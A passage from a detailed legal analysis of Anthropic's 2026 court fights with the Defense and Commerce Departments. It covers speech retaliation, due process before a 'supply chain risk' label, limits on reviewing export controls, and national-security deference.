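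Judge Henderson based her dissent on the statute, so she did not decide the speech claim. If the full court rehears the case and adopts her reading of the statute, it won't have to decide the claim either.

The two courts disagreed partly because they were considering different speech. The majority's timeline is good evidence that the Department did not punish Anthropic for its general views on AI safety, which officials had known about for years. Lin was concerned with Anthropic's more recent public criticism of the Department during the dispute. Officials' conduct before 2026 is weak evidence of how they would react to that criticism.

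The events of February are harder to interpret. Hegseth threatened the designation two days before Amodei publicly refused, and carried out the threat when his deadline passed, which fits the contract explanation. But the dispute was already in the press by then, and Amodei's statement of 26 February was both a refusal and a criticism, so it is unclear from the timing which of the two provoked the response.

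The government probably acted both because it wanted a contract term and because it resented being criticised. The legal test matters when motives are mixed like this. Under Lin's approach, speech only had to be a substantial factor, and the government then had to prove that it would have acted anyway. The D.C. Circuit majority never reached that second step because it found no causal link for the government to rebut. It was also reviewing only the Section 4713 exclusion, which is easier to explain as a buyer's decision than the Presidential Directive or the ban on private dealings.

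On this evidence, Lin has the better argument about the February posts, because a contract dispute cannot fully explain them. The Section 4713 exclusion is a closer question. Michael's complaints about the press make it hard to find no causal connection at all, but the Department might have persuaded a court that it would also have excluded a company that refused quietly.

### When pressure becomes coercion

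Officials can also suppress speech by pressuring someone the speaker depends on. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent a book distributor lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not ban books, but it reminded the distributor that it could recommend prosecutions and that the police had the lists. A police officer then visited to ask what the distributor had done about the listed titles. The distributor stopped selling the books, and their publishers sued. The Supreme Court held that this was an unconstitutional system of informal censorship, even though the distributor had been legally free to ignore the commission.

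*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) involved more discreet pressure. According to the NRA's complaint, Maria Vullo, who regulated insurance companies in New York, told executives of the insurer Lloyd's that she would be less interested in pursuing its regulatory violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the NRA had stated a valid claim. Vullo could criticise the NRA as harshly as she liked and enforce insurance law against real violations, but she could not use the threat of enforcement to suppress gun advocacy.

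A plaintiff therefore has to show that a reasonable person would understand the official's conduct, in context, as a threat of government action, and that the official made it to punish or suppress the plaintiff's speech. Courts look at several factors:

- the official's wording and tone
- whether the official has regulatory power over the person who received the message
- whether that person took it as a threat
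- whether the official mentioned any consequences of refusing

None of these factors decides a case alone. An official who never mentions consequences may still be making a threat if her listeners know she can impose them.

A polite request usually passes this test because persuading people is a normal part of governing. A general may ask a newspaper to hold back a story about troop movements, and the editor may agree because she thinks he is right. If every such request were unconstitutional, officials could hardly speak to the press.

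*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) shows how difficult it is for third parties to challenge government pressure on a company. Two states and five social media users sued over federal officials' efforts to get platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring the case, because they had not connected particular removals to particular officials. The platforms had their own reasons to moderate content and had started before much of the pressure began. Since the plaintiffs wanted an injunction, they also had to show that the government was likely to cause them further harm, and they could not. The Court therefore did not decide whether the officials' messages, some of which were angry and persistent, amounted to coercion.

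The Hegseth Directive resembles *Vullo* most closely. Vullo allegedly pressed insurers to drop the NRA, and Hegseth told military contractors to drop Anthropic. He was much more explicit than she was, and he controlled contracts those companies badly wanted. Government lawyers could argue that the cases differ because he was worried about sabotage, not advocacy, but his motive is disputed. Lin cited *Vullo* for a related point, that the government can violate the First Amendment by attacking a speaker's business relationships even though those relationships are not themselves speech.

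The White House's request that OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6 would be much harder to challenge. OpenAI had reason to take the request as a threat, but officials apparently wanted to prevent cyberattacks, not to suppress an opinion. A customer without access could overcome one problem the plaintiffs faced in *Murthy*, linking their harm to the government, because OpenAI said publicly that it had acted at the government's request. But once the model was available to everyone, the customer would have had trouble showing any future harm that an injunction could prevent.

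Winning damages for coercion is also difficult. In 2025, after *Vullo* went back to the lower courts, the federal appeals court in New York held that Vullo had qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless the law was clearly established when they acted.

### The law firm orders and the federal unions

In 2025, President Trump issued executive orders against several law firms that had represented his opponents or employed lawyers who had investigated him. The orders included directions to agencies to suspend the firms' security clearances, restrict their access to federal buildings and require government contractors to disclose any business with the firms. The disclosure requirement threatened the firms' income much as the Hegseth Directive threatened Anthropic's, by making clients choose between a supplier and the government.

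Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale (which now represents Anthropic) and Susman Godfrey sued in Washington, D.C. Between May and June 2025, four different judges struck down the orders against them. A main ground was that the orders retaliated against the firms for protected speech and legal work. Nine other firms instead made agreements with the administration, promising free legal work worth almost $1 billion in total.

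The government appealed all four rulings to the D.C. Circuit. The American Bar Association has a separate lawsuit over the orders. According to Law360's *DOJ Renews Bid To Oust Susman From ABA Trump EO Case*, the Justice Department wants the judge to disqualify Susman Godfrey from representing the association because the firm's lawyers might have to testify.

The law firm cases help Anthropic, but they were easier to decide. The President said in the orders that he objected to the firms' clients, lawyers and past cases, and there was no disputed contract term that could have explained his actions.

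The government can cite a more recent decision, *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump* (2026), in which the Ninth Circuit upheld an order that ended collective bargaining at many federal agencies on national security grounds. Unions that had opposed the administration called the order retaliation and pointed to hostile remarks about them in talking points released with it. According to Lin, the judges found that the order contained no retaliatory language and had a "legitimate grounding in national security concerns", and concluded that the President would have issued it even without hostility towards the unions.

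Lin was bound by that decision, so she had to explain why Anthropic's case was different. She wrote that the measures against Anthropic themselves contained the retaliatory language and that the government had identified no legitimate security reason for such broad prohibitions.

| Case | Measure | Where the hostile language appeared | Result on the speech claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law firms (2025) | Loss of clearances and access, and pressure on clients | In the orders | The firms won at trial level; the government appealed |
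| Federal unions (2026) | End of collective bargaining at many agencies | In separate talking points | The government won |
| Anthropic in California | Government-wide ban, ban on contractors' dealings, Section 3252 designation | In the posts and the risk memorandum | Anthropic won |
| Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit | Section 4713 exclusion | In Hegseth's post | The government won |

These results give an administration that wants to punish a critic an incentive to word its order neutrally, cite national security and leave its opinions of the critic out of the record, because doing so improves its chances in court. Courts applying the test are therefore more likely to detect careless retaliation than careful retaliation. Judges can hardly infer a bad motive from a neutrally worded order alone, but a measure's breadth or timing may still reveal one.

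### Does an export letter restrict speech?

A company could bring a retaliation claim over an export letter whether or not its model counts as speech, because the claim depends only on why the government acted. Hegseth's public satisfaction with the June letter to Anthropic would be some evidence of motive, although Howard Lutnick sent the letter and the government had a security explanation. A company could separately argue that the licence requirement itself restricts speech, like a rule requiring authors to get permission before publishing.

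The best-known case on this question is *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), which was about encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code. The government told him he needed an export licence. A Ninth Circuit panel ruled 2–1 for Bernstein. It reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. The licensing rules were therefore a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking, and they gave officials too much discretion. The rules set a 90-day limit for most decisions but no limit once an application went to the President.

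*Bernstein v. Department of Justice* has less authority than its reputation suggests. The full court withdrew the decision to rehear the case, the government relaxed its encryption rules, and no final appeals ruling followed. Another appeals court agreed in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function rather than its expression.

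Anthropic's researchers would have the strongest claim under these cases, since an engineer who shows a foreign colleague source code or explains a model's design is communicating. A claim based on the model's weights would be weaker, because the weights are billions of numbers that nobody reads for their ideas, and the *Bernstein* panel limited its reasoning to source code. A court would probably treat restrictions on the weights as regulating what a machine can do, and would uphold them if the government had a good security reason and did not restrict much more than it needed to.

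The June letter mostly affected people using a running model, and courts have not settled whether a model's answers are speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the maker of a chatbot after her son's suicide, and the company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. A federal judge in Florida was not prepared to hold at that early stage that the words were speech, but she allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive speech. That may be a better argument for developers because it doesn't depend on whether a model can be a speaker. For example, a reader in Ohio has an interest in getting an answer about history from Fable whether or not anyone at Anthropic meant to say it.

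Anthropic could argue instead that Claude's answers reflect the company's own choices. The Supreme Court held in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that a platform can be expressing itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts under its own standards. Anthropic chooses the principles that Claude learns, and Dorf on Law observes that models like Claude are "in a sense built out of expression". But nobody at the company chooses or sees most of Claude's sentences, and many of its outputs are code that a user simply runs.

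The same question arises when the government wants a developer to change a model. Dorf on Law suggests a possible claim under *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that a state could not force a designer to create wedding websites carrying messages she disagreed with. The digital rights group EFF agrees with Anthropic that the government may not force a company to rewrite its code for the government's purposes. But Harlow told Lin that the Department had never asked for a special model and only wanted to use the existing one without outside limits. If that is right, the Department was demanding a change to the contract, and a developer could bring this claim only if an official demanded retraining.

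This argument also carries a risk for the developer. The more firmly Anthropic maintains that Claude's behaviour expresses the company's values, the more easily the Department can argue, as the D.C. Circuit majority accepted, that those values could determine whether Claude follows an order.

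## Notice and the right to answer before a company is labelled

A company that loses a government contract usually has no constitutional right to a hearing, because agencies may choose their own suppliers. If an army base switches bakeries, the Constitution doesn't entitle the old one to an explanation. But if the Army publicly declares the old bakery's bread unsafe and bars the bakery from all future bids, the bakery may have a right to be heard first.

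The right to notice and a reply comes from the Fifth Amendment, which bars the federal government from taking a person's liberty or property without due process of law. Courts treat corporations as persons for this purpose. Due process normally requires officials to tell the company what they intend to do and why, and to consider its reply before deciding. Congress can add steps, as it did in Section 4713, but it can't remove the ones the Constitution requires.

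### Stigma-plus

A company must first show that the government took something the Constitution protects. Under a doctrine called stigma-plus, damage to the company's reputation counts only if the company also lost a legal right or status.

The doctrine goes back to *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971). A police chief posted a notice in every liquor shop in a Wisconsin town, banning sales of alcohol to a named woman for a year. The Supreme Court held that he should have given her a hearing first, because the notice disgraced her and also took away a right that her neighbours still had. Five years later, in *Paul v. Davis*, a man sued after police put his photograph on a flyer of "active shoplifters". He lost because the flyer hurt his reputation but did not change what the law allowed him to do.

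In *General Electric v. Jackson* (2010), the D.C. Circuit described two kinds of loss that can supply the "plus". The government may have taken away a legal benefit, such as the right to compete for government contracts on equal terms, or the stigma may be so severe that it largely shuts the company out of its trade. General Electric could show neither. It complained that federal pollution clean-up orders lowered its share price and raised its borrowing costs, but the court held that due process does not protect against losses caused by the market's reaction to an order. That holding is a problem for any company whose main complaint is that a label frightened its customers.

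### Two Chinese companies on the Pentagon's list

Every year the Secretary of Defense must publish a list of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States. The Defense Department can't buy from a listed company, and the Departments of Homeland Security and Energy can't give it certain contracts, grants or loans. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit decided two cases about the list four days apart, and the results differed because the companies based their claims on different losses.

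In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, the Chinese drone maker DJI argued only that the label had shut it out of its trade. Two large customers had stopped buying from it, and several states had banned their agencies from using its drones. Judge Garcia (2026) wrote that these losses fell well short of that, since DJI still led the world market. He contrasted DJI with a dairy company that sold almost entirely to the government and was effectively put out of business by an official finding of dishonesty. DJI had mentioned that it could no longer contract with the Department, but it forfeited the point because it never argued that this exclusion was enough by itself.

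Hesai, which makes laser sensors for self-driving cars, did make that argument and won. Judge Garcia (2026), in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, held that the label together with automatic exclusion from government contracts met the test. The government objected that Hesai had not named any contract it wanted. The court answered that what mattered was Hesai's loss of the right to be considered.

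The Secretary therefore should have shown Hesai the unclassified evidence and let it respond, at least in writing, before listing it. The court took this rule from its earlier cases on foreign terrorist organisations. Officials can postpone these steps only if they show a "particularized need". The government said a company with advance warning might move assets or conceal its owners to hide its ties to Beijing. The court was not persuaded, partly because the Secretary had already listed Hesai once, in January 2024, and the company knew he was interested in it.

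The court agreed with Hesai that it had not had a proper chance to respond, and sent the case back so that the Secretary could give it one. The court left the 2024 listing in force in the meantime. The Secretary had listed Hesai again in June 2026, before the court ruled.

In a due process claim, a company asks for a fair chance to change the official's mind, but the official may still reach the same decision. A company can sometimes get more by challenging the government's reasons. On 7 August a federal judge in Washington barred the Department from enforcing the same label against WuXi AppTec, a Chinese pharmaceutical services company, while its case continues. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) reports that the judge found all three of the Department's reasons factually deficient and the listing probably arbitrary under the APA.

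### Weighing the procedure used against Anthropic

Judge Lin of the Northern District of California found that Anthropic met the stigma-plus test, relying on *Hesai*, which had been decided nine days earlier. The government had officially called the company an adversary and a security risk, and its orders took away Anthropic's right to compete for federal work. Government lawyers pointed out that some agencies had not yet obeyed the Presidential Directive. Lin thought this was irrelevant because the question was what the orders prohibited, not how quickly agencies carried them out.

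Once a company has a protected interest, a court has to decide how much procedure it should get, and when. Lin used the balance from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which has three parts:

1. How important is the private interest?
2. How likely is the existing procedure to produce a mistake, and how much would extra safeguards help?
3. How strong is the government's interest, including its interest in avoiding the cost and delay of those safeguards?

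George Eldridge lost his disability benefits without an in-person hearing. The Supreme Court ruled against him because such decisions mostly depend on medical reports and he could have a full hearing later. But before officials stopped the payments, they had told him their tentative conclusion and reasons and invited him to reply in writing. Anthropic received less process than the Court accepted in Eldridge's case.

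Lin thought the first and third parts could both weigh heavily. Anthropic's reputation and eligibility for federal work were plainly valuable, and so is national security when the danger is real and urgent. Her decision therefore depended largely on the risk of a mistake.

Her main example was Emil Michael's claim that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government never supported this claim with evidence. The Department had also been auditing its installed models for tampering, and its lawyers did not say the audit had found any.

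Anthropic knew in February that the Department objected to its contract terms and might designate it for refusing to change them. But it did not learn of the claim that it could switch off a deployed model until the lawsuit, so it had no reason to deny this earlier. It could have explained in a page that it has no access to an installed model.

The extra safeguard would have taken very little effort. Michael had been exchanging emails with Dario Amodei since December, so he could have sent him a draft of the memorandum and asked what was wrong with it.

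Under *Hesai*, a company does not have to prove that its reply would have worked, because nobody can know what an official would have done with evidence he never saw. An answer may well not have changed Hegseth's decision. He had already called it "final", and when the claim failed, government lawyers defended the designation on other grounds. But a written reply also becomes part of the file that a court later reviews, so if Anthropic's explanation had been in it, the Department would have had to say why it acted anyway.

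### When the evidence is classified

Officials often can't show a company everything they know. The D.C. Circuit addressed this problem in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014). Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese citizens, bought four small companies developing wind farms in Oregon, in and around restricted Navy airspace. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of departments that reviews foreign purchases for security risks, objected. President Obama then ordered Ralls to sell the companies.

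Ralls had met with the committee's officials and sent them its arguments, but they never told it what evidence they had, so it could only guess which concerns to address. The court held that Ralls was entitled to notice of the action, access to the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it, but not to the classified evidence.

If the important evidence is all classified, this rule may give a company very little. Courts and agencies have a few ways to deal with that:

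- **An unclassified summary.** Officials could write "we believe the vendor can alter the model after installation" without revealing who told them so.
- **A lawyer with a security clearance.** The lawyer can see the evidence and challenge it, though usually without discussing it with the client. In *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Treasury* (2012), the Ninth Circuit held that the government should have considered either a summary or a cleared lawyer before relying on secret evidence against an Oregon charity, although it found the error harmless.
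- **Private review by the judge.** This is the weakest protection, because a judge reading alone may not notice a technical mistake that the company would spot at once.

In the DJI case, the Secretary had to find, among other things, that the company contributed to China's defense industry. He blacked out his entire explanation for that finding and gave the full version only to the court. The appeals court rejected the trial judge's view that the unclassified record alone could support the finding, and sent the case back.

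Secrecy was not a serious obstacle in Anthropic's case. The government argued that Section 3252 allows it to limit what it discloses, but it had filed the whole record on the court's public docket. Anthropic also held a Top Secret facility clearance, so the Department could probably have discussed even classified concerns with some of the company's staff.

### The argument from urgency

The government's better argument was that it could not wait to give notice first. Due process allows officials to act without warning when a warning would defeat the purpose of acting. Police may seize a smuggler's yacht without notice because he could sail it away, and the Treasury may freeze a suspected terrorist group's bank account without notice because the group could move the money within minutes. Claude was in use on military systems during a conflict, and if the Department was right about the danger,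 a month's delay could lead to deaths.

Government lawyers added that Anthropic could ask for reconsideration or sue afterwards. Lin held that these later remedies were not enough without a strong reason for skipping the earlier steps, and she found none. The Department's fear about future models was not urgent, because the Department decides when to install them. She accepted that many Section 3252 designations can lawfully come without advance notice, but Anthropic was an American company with a large federal business, and nobody had shown that the danger was immediate.

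The other designation rested on Section 4713, which lets an agency delay notice in urgent cases. The D.C. Circuit majority rejected Anthropic's due process challenge to that designation, holding that the Department had promptly told the company about the exclusion and the reasons for it, and had then given it a fair opportunity to contest them.

The Department's letter came within a day, but by Anthropic's account the determination itself arrived 15 days later, so how prompt the notice was depends on which of the two counts as notice. Anthropic had a chance to argue its case afterwards, when it asked the Department to reconsider.

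The Department's timetable weakens the claim of urgency. Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the contract term, but his department allowed up to 180 days to remove Claude. The Department could have given the ordinary 30 days' notice and still removed the software on the same date. To address the fair concern that contractors would keep building Claude into new systems during those 30 days, it could have used its ordinary freedom as a buyer to delay new orders for a month, without officially labelling anyone a risk.

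The ruling is also hard to reconcile with *Hesai*, which three other judges of the same court had decided 38 days earlier. In *Hesai*, a Chinese company on a list of Chinese military companies had a right to see the evidence before the Secretary acted, whereas here an American company got that chance only afterwards. One panel can't overrule another, so later courts will have to distinguish the two cases. The most plausible distinction is that Claude was already in military systems during a conflict, while Hesai's sensors posed no comparable emergency. The emergency clause in Section 4713 helps the government less than it may seem, because Congress can't decide by statute how much process the Constitution requires. Hegseth had also threatened Amodei with the designation in person, so advance notice would hardly have alerted the company to anything new, as was true in *Hesai*.

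### What an export letter would require

The June export letter to Anthropic took effect on receipt and did not explain why the licence requirement was necessary. Neither court has ruled on the letter, but their reasoning can apply to it.

Anthropic would first need to show a protected interest. The Supreme Court has said since *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904) that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries, so a claim based only on lost exports would be weak. A stigma-plus claim looks more promising because Anthropic, like the woman in Wisconsin, lost a right that others in its position kept. Its competitors could still serve foreign customers without a licence.

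The stigma is harder to establish. Commerce can keep such letters confidential, and a confidential letter does little damage to a company's reputation. Anthropic itself announced this one, because it had to explain why its models had disappeared. A senior official then publicly accused the company of recklessness. That helps Anthropic's case, but a court might say that the stigma came from the official's accusation and not from the licence requirement.

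If Anthropic overcame that obstacle, the government would have a stronger case for urgency than it had in March. Fable was already available to the public, and officials believed that someone had found a way around its safeguards. Thirty days' notice would make no sense if hackers could use the model in the meantime. On those facts, even Lin might have let Commerce act before giving notice.

But urgency only postpones the company's chance to respond. Under *Ralls* and *Hesai*, Commerce would afterwards have to give Anthropic the unclassified evidence and consider its answer. Anthropic had some opportunity to argue its case in the talks that followed the letter, but it said officials had described the jailbreak only verbally, which makes a technical claim hard to check. Even the D.C. Circuit's more lenient ruling relied on the Department having promptly explained its reasons, so the letter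 might fail that test too if Anthropic's account is right.

Commerce could have fixed most of this without slowing down. It could have attached a one-page unclassified summary of the jailbreak to the letter, named an official to receive the company's reply, and promised a written decision within a week. Anthropic could then have run the same test on Fable that weekend and reported whether the jailbreak gave users anything that other public models did not.

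## When courts can review these measures, and how fast

On 9 March 2026 Anthropic filed lawsuits in two courts because no single court could hear its whole case. A company's chance of stopping an administrative measure depends partly on which court Congress assigned to review it. For export controls, Congress barred the usual kind of lawsuit.

### Why Anthropic sued in two courts

A supplier challenges a Section 4713 exclusion in the D.C. Circuit under 41 U.S.C. § 1327 (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). The same law bars every other court from reviewing actions taken under Section 4713, so Judge Lin in California could not have reviewed Anthropic's exclusion.

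But § 1327 covers nothing else, so the D.C. Circuit could not use it to review the Presidential Directive, the ban on contractors' private dealings or the Section 3252 designation. Anthropic had to challenge those in a federal district court, and it chose the one in San Francisco, its home city.

Section 3252 has its own limit on lawsuits, which applies when the Secretary withholds his reasons. An article on the legal site Lawfare points out that the limit covers actions "under such authority", and that the phrase may refer only to the power to withhold reasons. If so, a court could still review the designation itself. The question stopped mattering in Anthropic's case once the government filed its reasons publicly.

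Even in the right court, a supplier can sue too early. In April the D.C. Circuit was unsure whether Anthropic was challenging an actual procurement action. If courts could not review a determination on its own, a supplier would have to wait until it lost a contract to sue, while customers left because the determination had been announced.

The other measures have their own courts and tests:

| Measure | Who can sue, and where | What the court asks | What it can order |
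|---|---|---|---|
| Section 3252 designation | The supplier, in a district court | Was it lawful, reasoned and properly made? (APA) | Set it aside; forbid its use |
| Section 4713 exclusion | A supplier that received notice, in the D.C. Circuit | Much the same, plus whether the record substantially supports it | Set it aside |
| Cancelled contract | The contractor, in the Court of Federal Claims or before a contract appeals board | Did the government breach the contract? | Mostly money |
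| Lost competition | A bidder with a real chance of winning, in the Court of Federal Claims | Was the award or its conditions unlawful or irrational? | Stop the award; repay bid costs |
| Debarment | The company, in a district court | The APA questions | Set it aside |
| Export letter | The developer, perhaps a customer, in a district court | Did it violate the Constitution or plainly exceed the statute? | Forbid enforcement |
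| Presidential order | Anyone it injures, in a district court, against the officials who carry it out | Did it violate the Constitution, or lack any legal basis? | Forbid officials to carry it out |
| Informal threat | A speaker it harmed, in a district court | Was it coercion aimed at speech? | Forbid a repeat, if one is likely |

A customer that relied on Claude for military work cannot use the route to review in the table's second row. Only a party that received notice can petition, and the Department has no duty to notify a supplier's customers.

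### The gap for export controls

Of these measures, only an informal request is harder to challenge than an export letter. In 50 U.S.C. § 4821, Congress exempted Commerce's actions under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) from the APA's sections on rulemaking, hearings and judicial review. Export laws have contained a similar exemption for decades, on the theory that controls are part of foreign policy and have to change quickly.

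The exemption removes the test that most undermined the Section 3252 designation. Lin could ask whether Hegseth had considered alternatives and whether his reasons fitted the evidence, but a judge reviewing Howard Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic could not ask those questions under the APA. The judge also could not fault Lutnick for ignoring years of official advice that remote access is not an export, although an unexplained reversal is a standard ground for overturning other agency decisions.

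Courts can still hear constitutional claims. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the CIA had dismissed an employee after he disclosed that he was gay. The Supreme Court held that the law gave the agency's director too much discretion for ordinary review, but that the employee could still argue that his dismissal violated the Constitution. Congress can bar such claims only by saying so very clearly, and § 4821 does not mention them. Anthropic could therefore have challenged the letter as retaliation or a denial of due process.

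The other surviving claim is that an official acted *ultra vires*, wholly outside his legal powers. The Supreme Court described this claim narrowly in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), comparing it to a Hail Mary pass, a long, desperate throw at the end of a football game. The commission had licensed a private company to store spent nuclear fuel in west Texas. The state and a local landowner objected that no statute allowed such a licence, but they couldn't use the normal route to court because they had not become parties to the licensing proceeding. The Court ruled by six votes to three that they could not bring an ultra vires claim instead. Such a claim is available only if an agency acted entirely in excess of its powers and against a "specific prohibition" in a statute. It is also unavailable where Congress has provided another adequate route to court or has closed off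 all others.

Export cases had already shown how hard this is. In 2020, Commerce put Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile maker, on a trade blacklist over alleged forced labour. The company argued that ECRA did not allow listings for human rights abuses. The D.C. Circuit denied a preliminary injunction in 2022 because the company could not show that Commerce had clearly violated a mandatory limit in the statute.

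Most of the good arguments against the June letter would fail this test. Whether a model is "technology", and whether using one remotely is an export, are disputes about what the statute means, and misreading a statute in a plausible way does not count as plainly violating it. The list of countries in the military intelligence rule is a fairly clear limit, but it appears in a regulation, not a statute. The best remaining argument is that ECRA imposes a specific, mandatory duty to allow public comment before Commerce identifies an emerging technology. The government would answer that a required step is not a prohibition, and that Commerce had asked for comments on AI in 2018.

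A challenger could try to avoid the test by arguing that § 4821 exempts only functions "under" ECRA, so an order outside ECRA gets full APA review. Judges would probably resist this argument because they would have to decide the whole case to determine whether they could hear it.

At least one prohibition in ECRA, the ban on charging fees for licence applications, is clear enough to support an ultra vires claim. Such a claim might have defeated the 15 per cent payments on chip sales to China, but the companies that made the payments wanted the licences and so had little reason to sue.

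### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

Anthropic negotiated over the June letter and did not sue, but one of its customers, the American legal technology company Legion LegalTech, did. It filed *Legion LegalTech v. United States* in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June, 11 days after the letter. Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would also seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that the complaint described a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, which Legion called integral to its platform. Legion argued that the order exceeded ECRA and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main sanctions statute.

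Legion first had to show standing, meaning an injury that the government caused and that a court could repair. Its injury was plain, but the letter did not forbid Anthropic to serve American companies, so the government could argue that Anthropic had chosen to cut Legion off. Legion had a good answer, because Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones and had shut everyone out to comply. In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), the Supreme Court let fuel producers challenge rules imposed on carmakers, since rules that favour electric cars predictably reduce fuel sales. Legion's loss was at least as predictable, and Anthropic clearly wanted to restore the service, so a ruling against the letter would probably repair the injury.

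The merits looked worse. Section 4821 excludes the APA, under which courts vacate agency orders, so Legion would probably have needed an injunction or a declaration instead. The government had also not published the letter when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) examined it, which makes it hard for outsiders to say exactly which legal limit an official has crossed.

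Commerce lifted the licence requirement on 30 June, a week after Legion sued. No ruling appears to have followed, and it is unclear whether Legion withdrew the case. A court would normally dismiss such a case as moot, because an order against a restriction that no longer exists would change nothing.

Legion could have tried two exceptions. Under the first, a defendant that voluntarily stops the challenged conduct has to show that the conduct can't reasonably be expected to resume. This helps Legion, because Commerce never conceded that the letter was unlawful and could send another at any time. The second covers disputes that are "capable of repetition, yet evading review". An 18-day shutdown is too short to litigate fully, but Legion would also have to show a reasonable expectation that the government would cut off Legion again, not just some other AI customer. That is difficult after a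 single letter about two models. Commerce can therefore impose a worldwide restriction for two or three weeks with little risk that a judge will rule on it.

### Why a presidential order is harder to attack

A company can't sue the President under the APA, and judges almost never issue orders against him personally. Government lawyers argued that Judge Lin of the Northern District of California therefore could not declare the Presidential Directive unlawful. She answered that Anthropic had not sued the President. The company wanted an order to stop agencies from carrying out the directive, like the one the steel companies obtained against Truman's Commerce Secretary in *Youngstown*.

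Besides knowing whom to sue, the company needs a legal claim. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), senators and shipyard workers tried to save the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard by arguing that the President had approved its closure without following the base-closing law. The Supreme Court held that a president who exceeds his authority under a statute has not necessarily violated the Constitution, because otherwise every dispute about a statute would become a constitutional case.

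Lin relied on *Dalton* when she rejected Anthropic's ultra vires claim. Anthropic had cited four provisions on excluding suppliers from federal competitions, but only as examples, and did not claim that the President had violated any of them.

She held only that Anthropic had not proved that the law bars a president from blacklisting a company. She contrasted its claim with *Nebraska v. Su* (2024), in which states relied on a particular procurement statute to challenge President Biden's minimum wage for federal contractors and won in the Ninth Circuit. A future supplier could bring a similar challenge under the laws that require open competition. Anthropic may have had little reason to argue this at length, because its free speech claim covered the same order and offered the same remedy.

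### The March injunction and the April refusal

Judge Lin granted a preliminary injunction 17 days after Anthropic sued, and the D.C. Circuit refused a stay 13 days after that. The tests for a preliminary injunction and a stay are nearly the same. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* contrasts her 43-page ruling with the appeals court's four-page ruling. Most of the difference in length comes from the merits, which she examined and the appeals court deliberately did not address.

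The courts disagreed about what Anthropic stood to lose. Lin's March ruling in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, begins by placing the case in "an important public debate". The D.C. Circuit called the company's interests "primarily financial in nature". It reasoned that a hearing was valuable to Anthropic only as a way to keep its contracts, and that the company had not shown that it had spoken less since the lawsuit began. The judges quoted Dario Amodei's public assurance that the "vast majority" of customers were unaffected, and his remark to staff that Claude had risen to second place in the app store.

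The judges weighed the company's losses against the burden of making the military "prolong its dealings with an unwanted vendor" during a war. They also thought the relationship had broken down, and cited Amodei's accusation that the Department was lying. They described the accusation as public, although Amodei had made it in a message to employees that reached the press.

How much a stay would have burdened the military is debatable. Lin's injunction had left the Department free to change suppliers, and a stay could have done the same. Hegseth had also required Anthropic to keep supplying the Department for up to six months. Anthropic pointed out that contradiction in its emergency motion, according to the D.C. Circuit's docket and case summary. The stronger concern is that, without the exclusion, the Department would have had to work out, contract by contract, which contractors could keep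 using Claude on military work.

The two decisions conflict less than they first appear to, because Lin was dealing with much larger losses. The measures before her covered every agency and contractors' private business. "Relatively contained" is a fairly accurate description of what remained by April, the loss of military work, but only because Lin had already blocked those broader measures.

The government appealed Lin's injunction but did not ask for an emergency stay. It presumably would have asked for one within days if the injunction had seriously endangered military operations.

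### How far courts defer on national security

The leading case on deference is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). An American group wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party to settle disputes peacefully and petition the United Nations. A federal law made that training a crime because the State Department had listed the party as a terrorist organisation. The group had no violent purpose, but the Supreme Court upheld the law as applied to it by six votes to three. The Court accepted the government's judgment that even peaceful help can free up a terrorist group's resources and make it look legitimate. The majority reasoned that officials trying to prevent future harm often have to act on informed judgment without hard proof.

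This helps the government considerably against Anthropic. Nobody can prove today how a future version of Claude will behave in a battle, and deference applies even when speech is at stake, as in *Holder*. Bloomberg reports that at the May hearing, Judges Katsas and Rao questioned whether the court could legally second-guess Hegseth's decision to reduce supply risk. In September they concluded that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority".

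But the *Holder* majority also warned that security concerns do not justify judges abandoning their role, and the case differs from Anthropic's in two important ways. Congress had found that any contribution to terrorist groups helps their crimes, and the State Department supported that finding with evidence about how the groups operate. In Anthropic's case, Hegseth had only a four-page memo. The law in *Holder* also left people free to praise the groups and campaign for them independently, whereas Anthropic complained that the government had punished independent advocacy.

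Deference is also easier to defend for some questions than for others. Officials are probably better than judges at predicting whether a vendor might become unreliable in wartime. But whether Anthropic can switch off a model on the Department's servers is a factual question about how the software works now, and both courts treated it as one. Lin relied on sworn evidence that the company could not, and the appeals court told the parties in its April order to explain whether and how Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery. Judges decide for themselves what a statute means, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Loper Bright* (2024).

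### What the August judgment ordered

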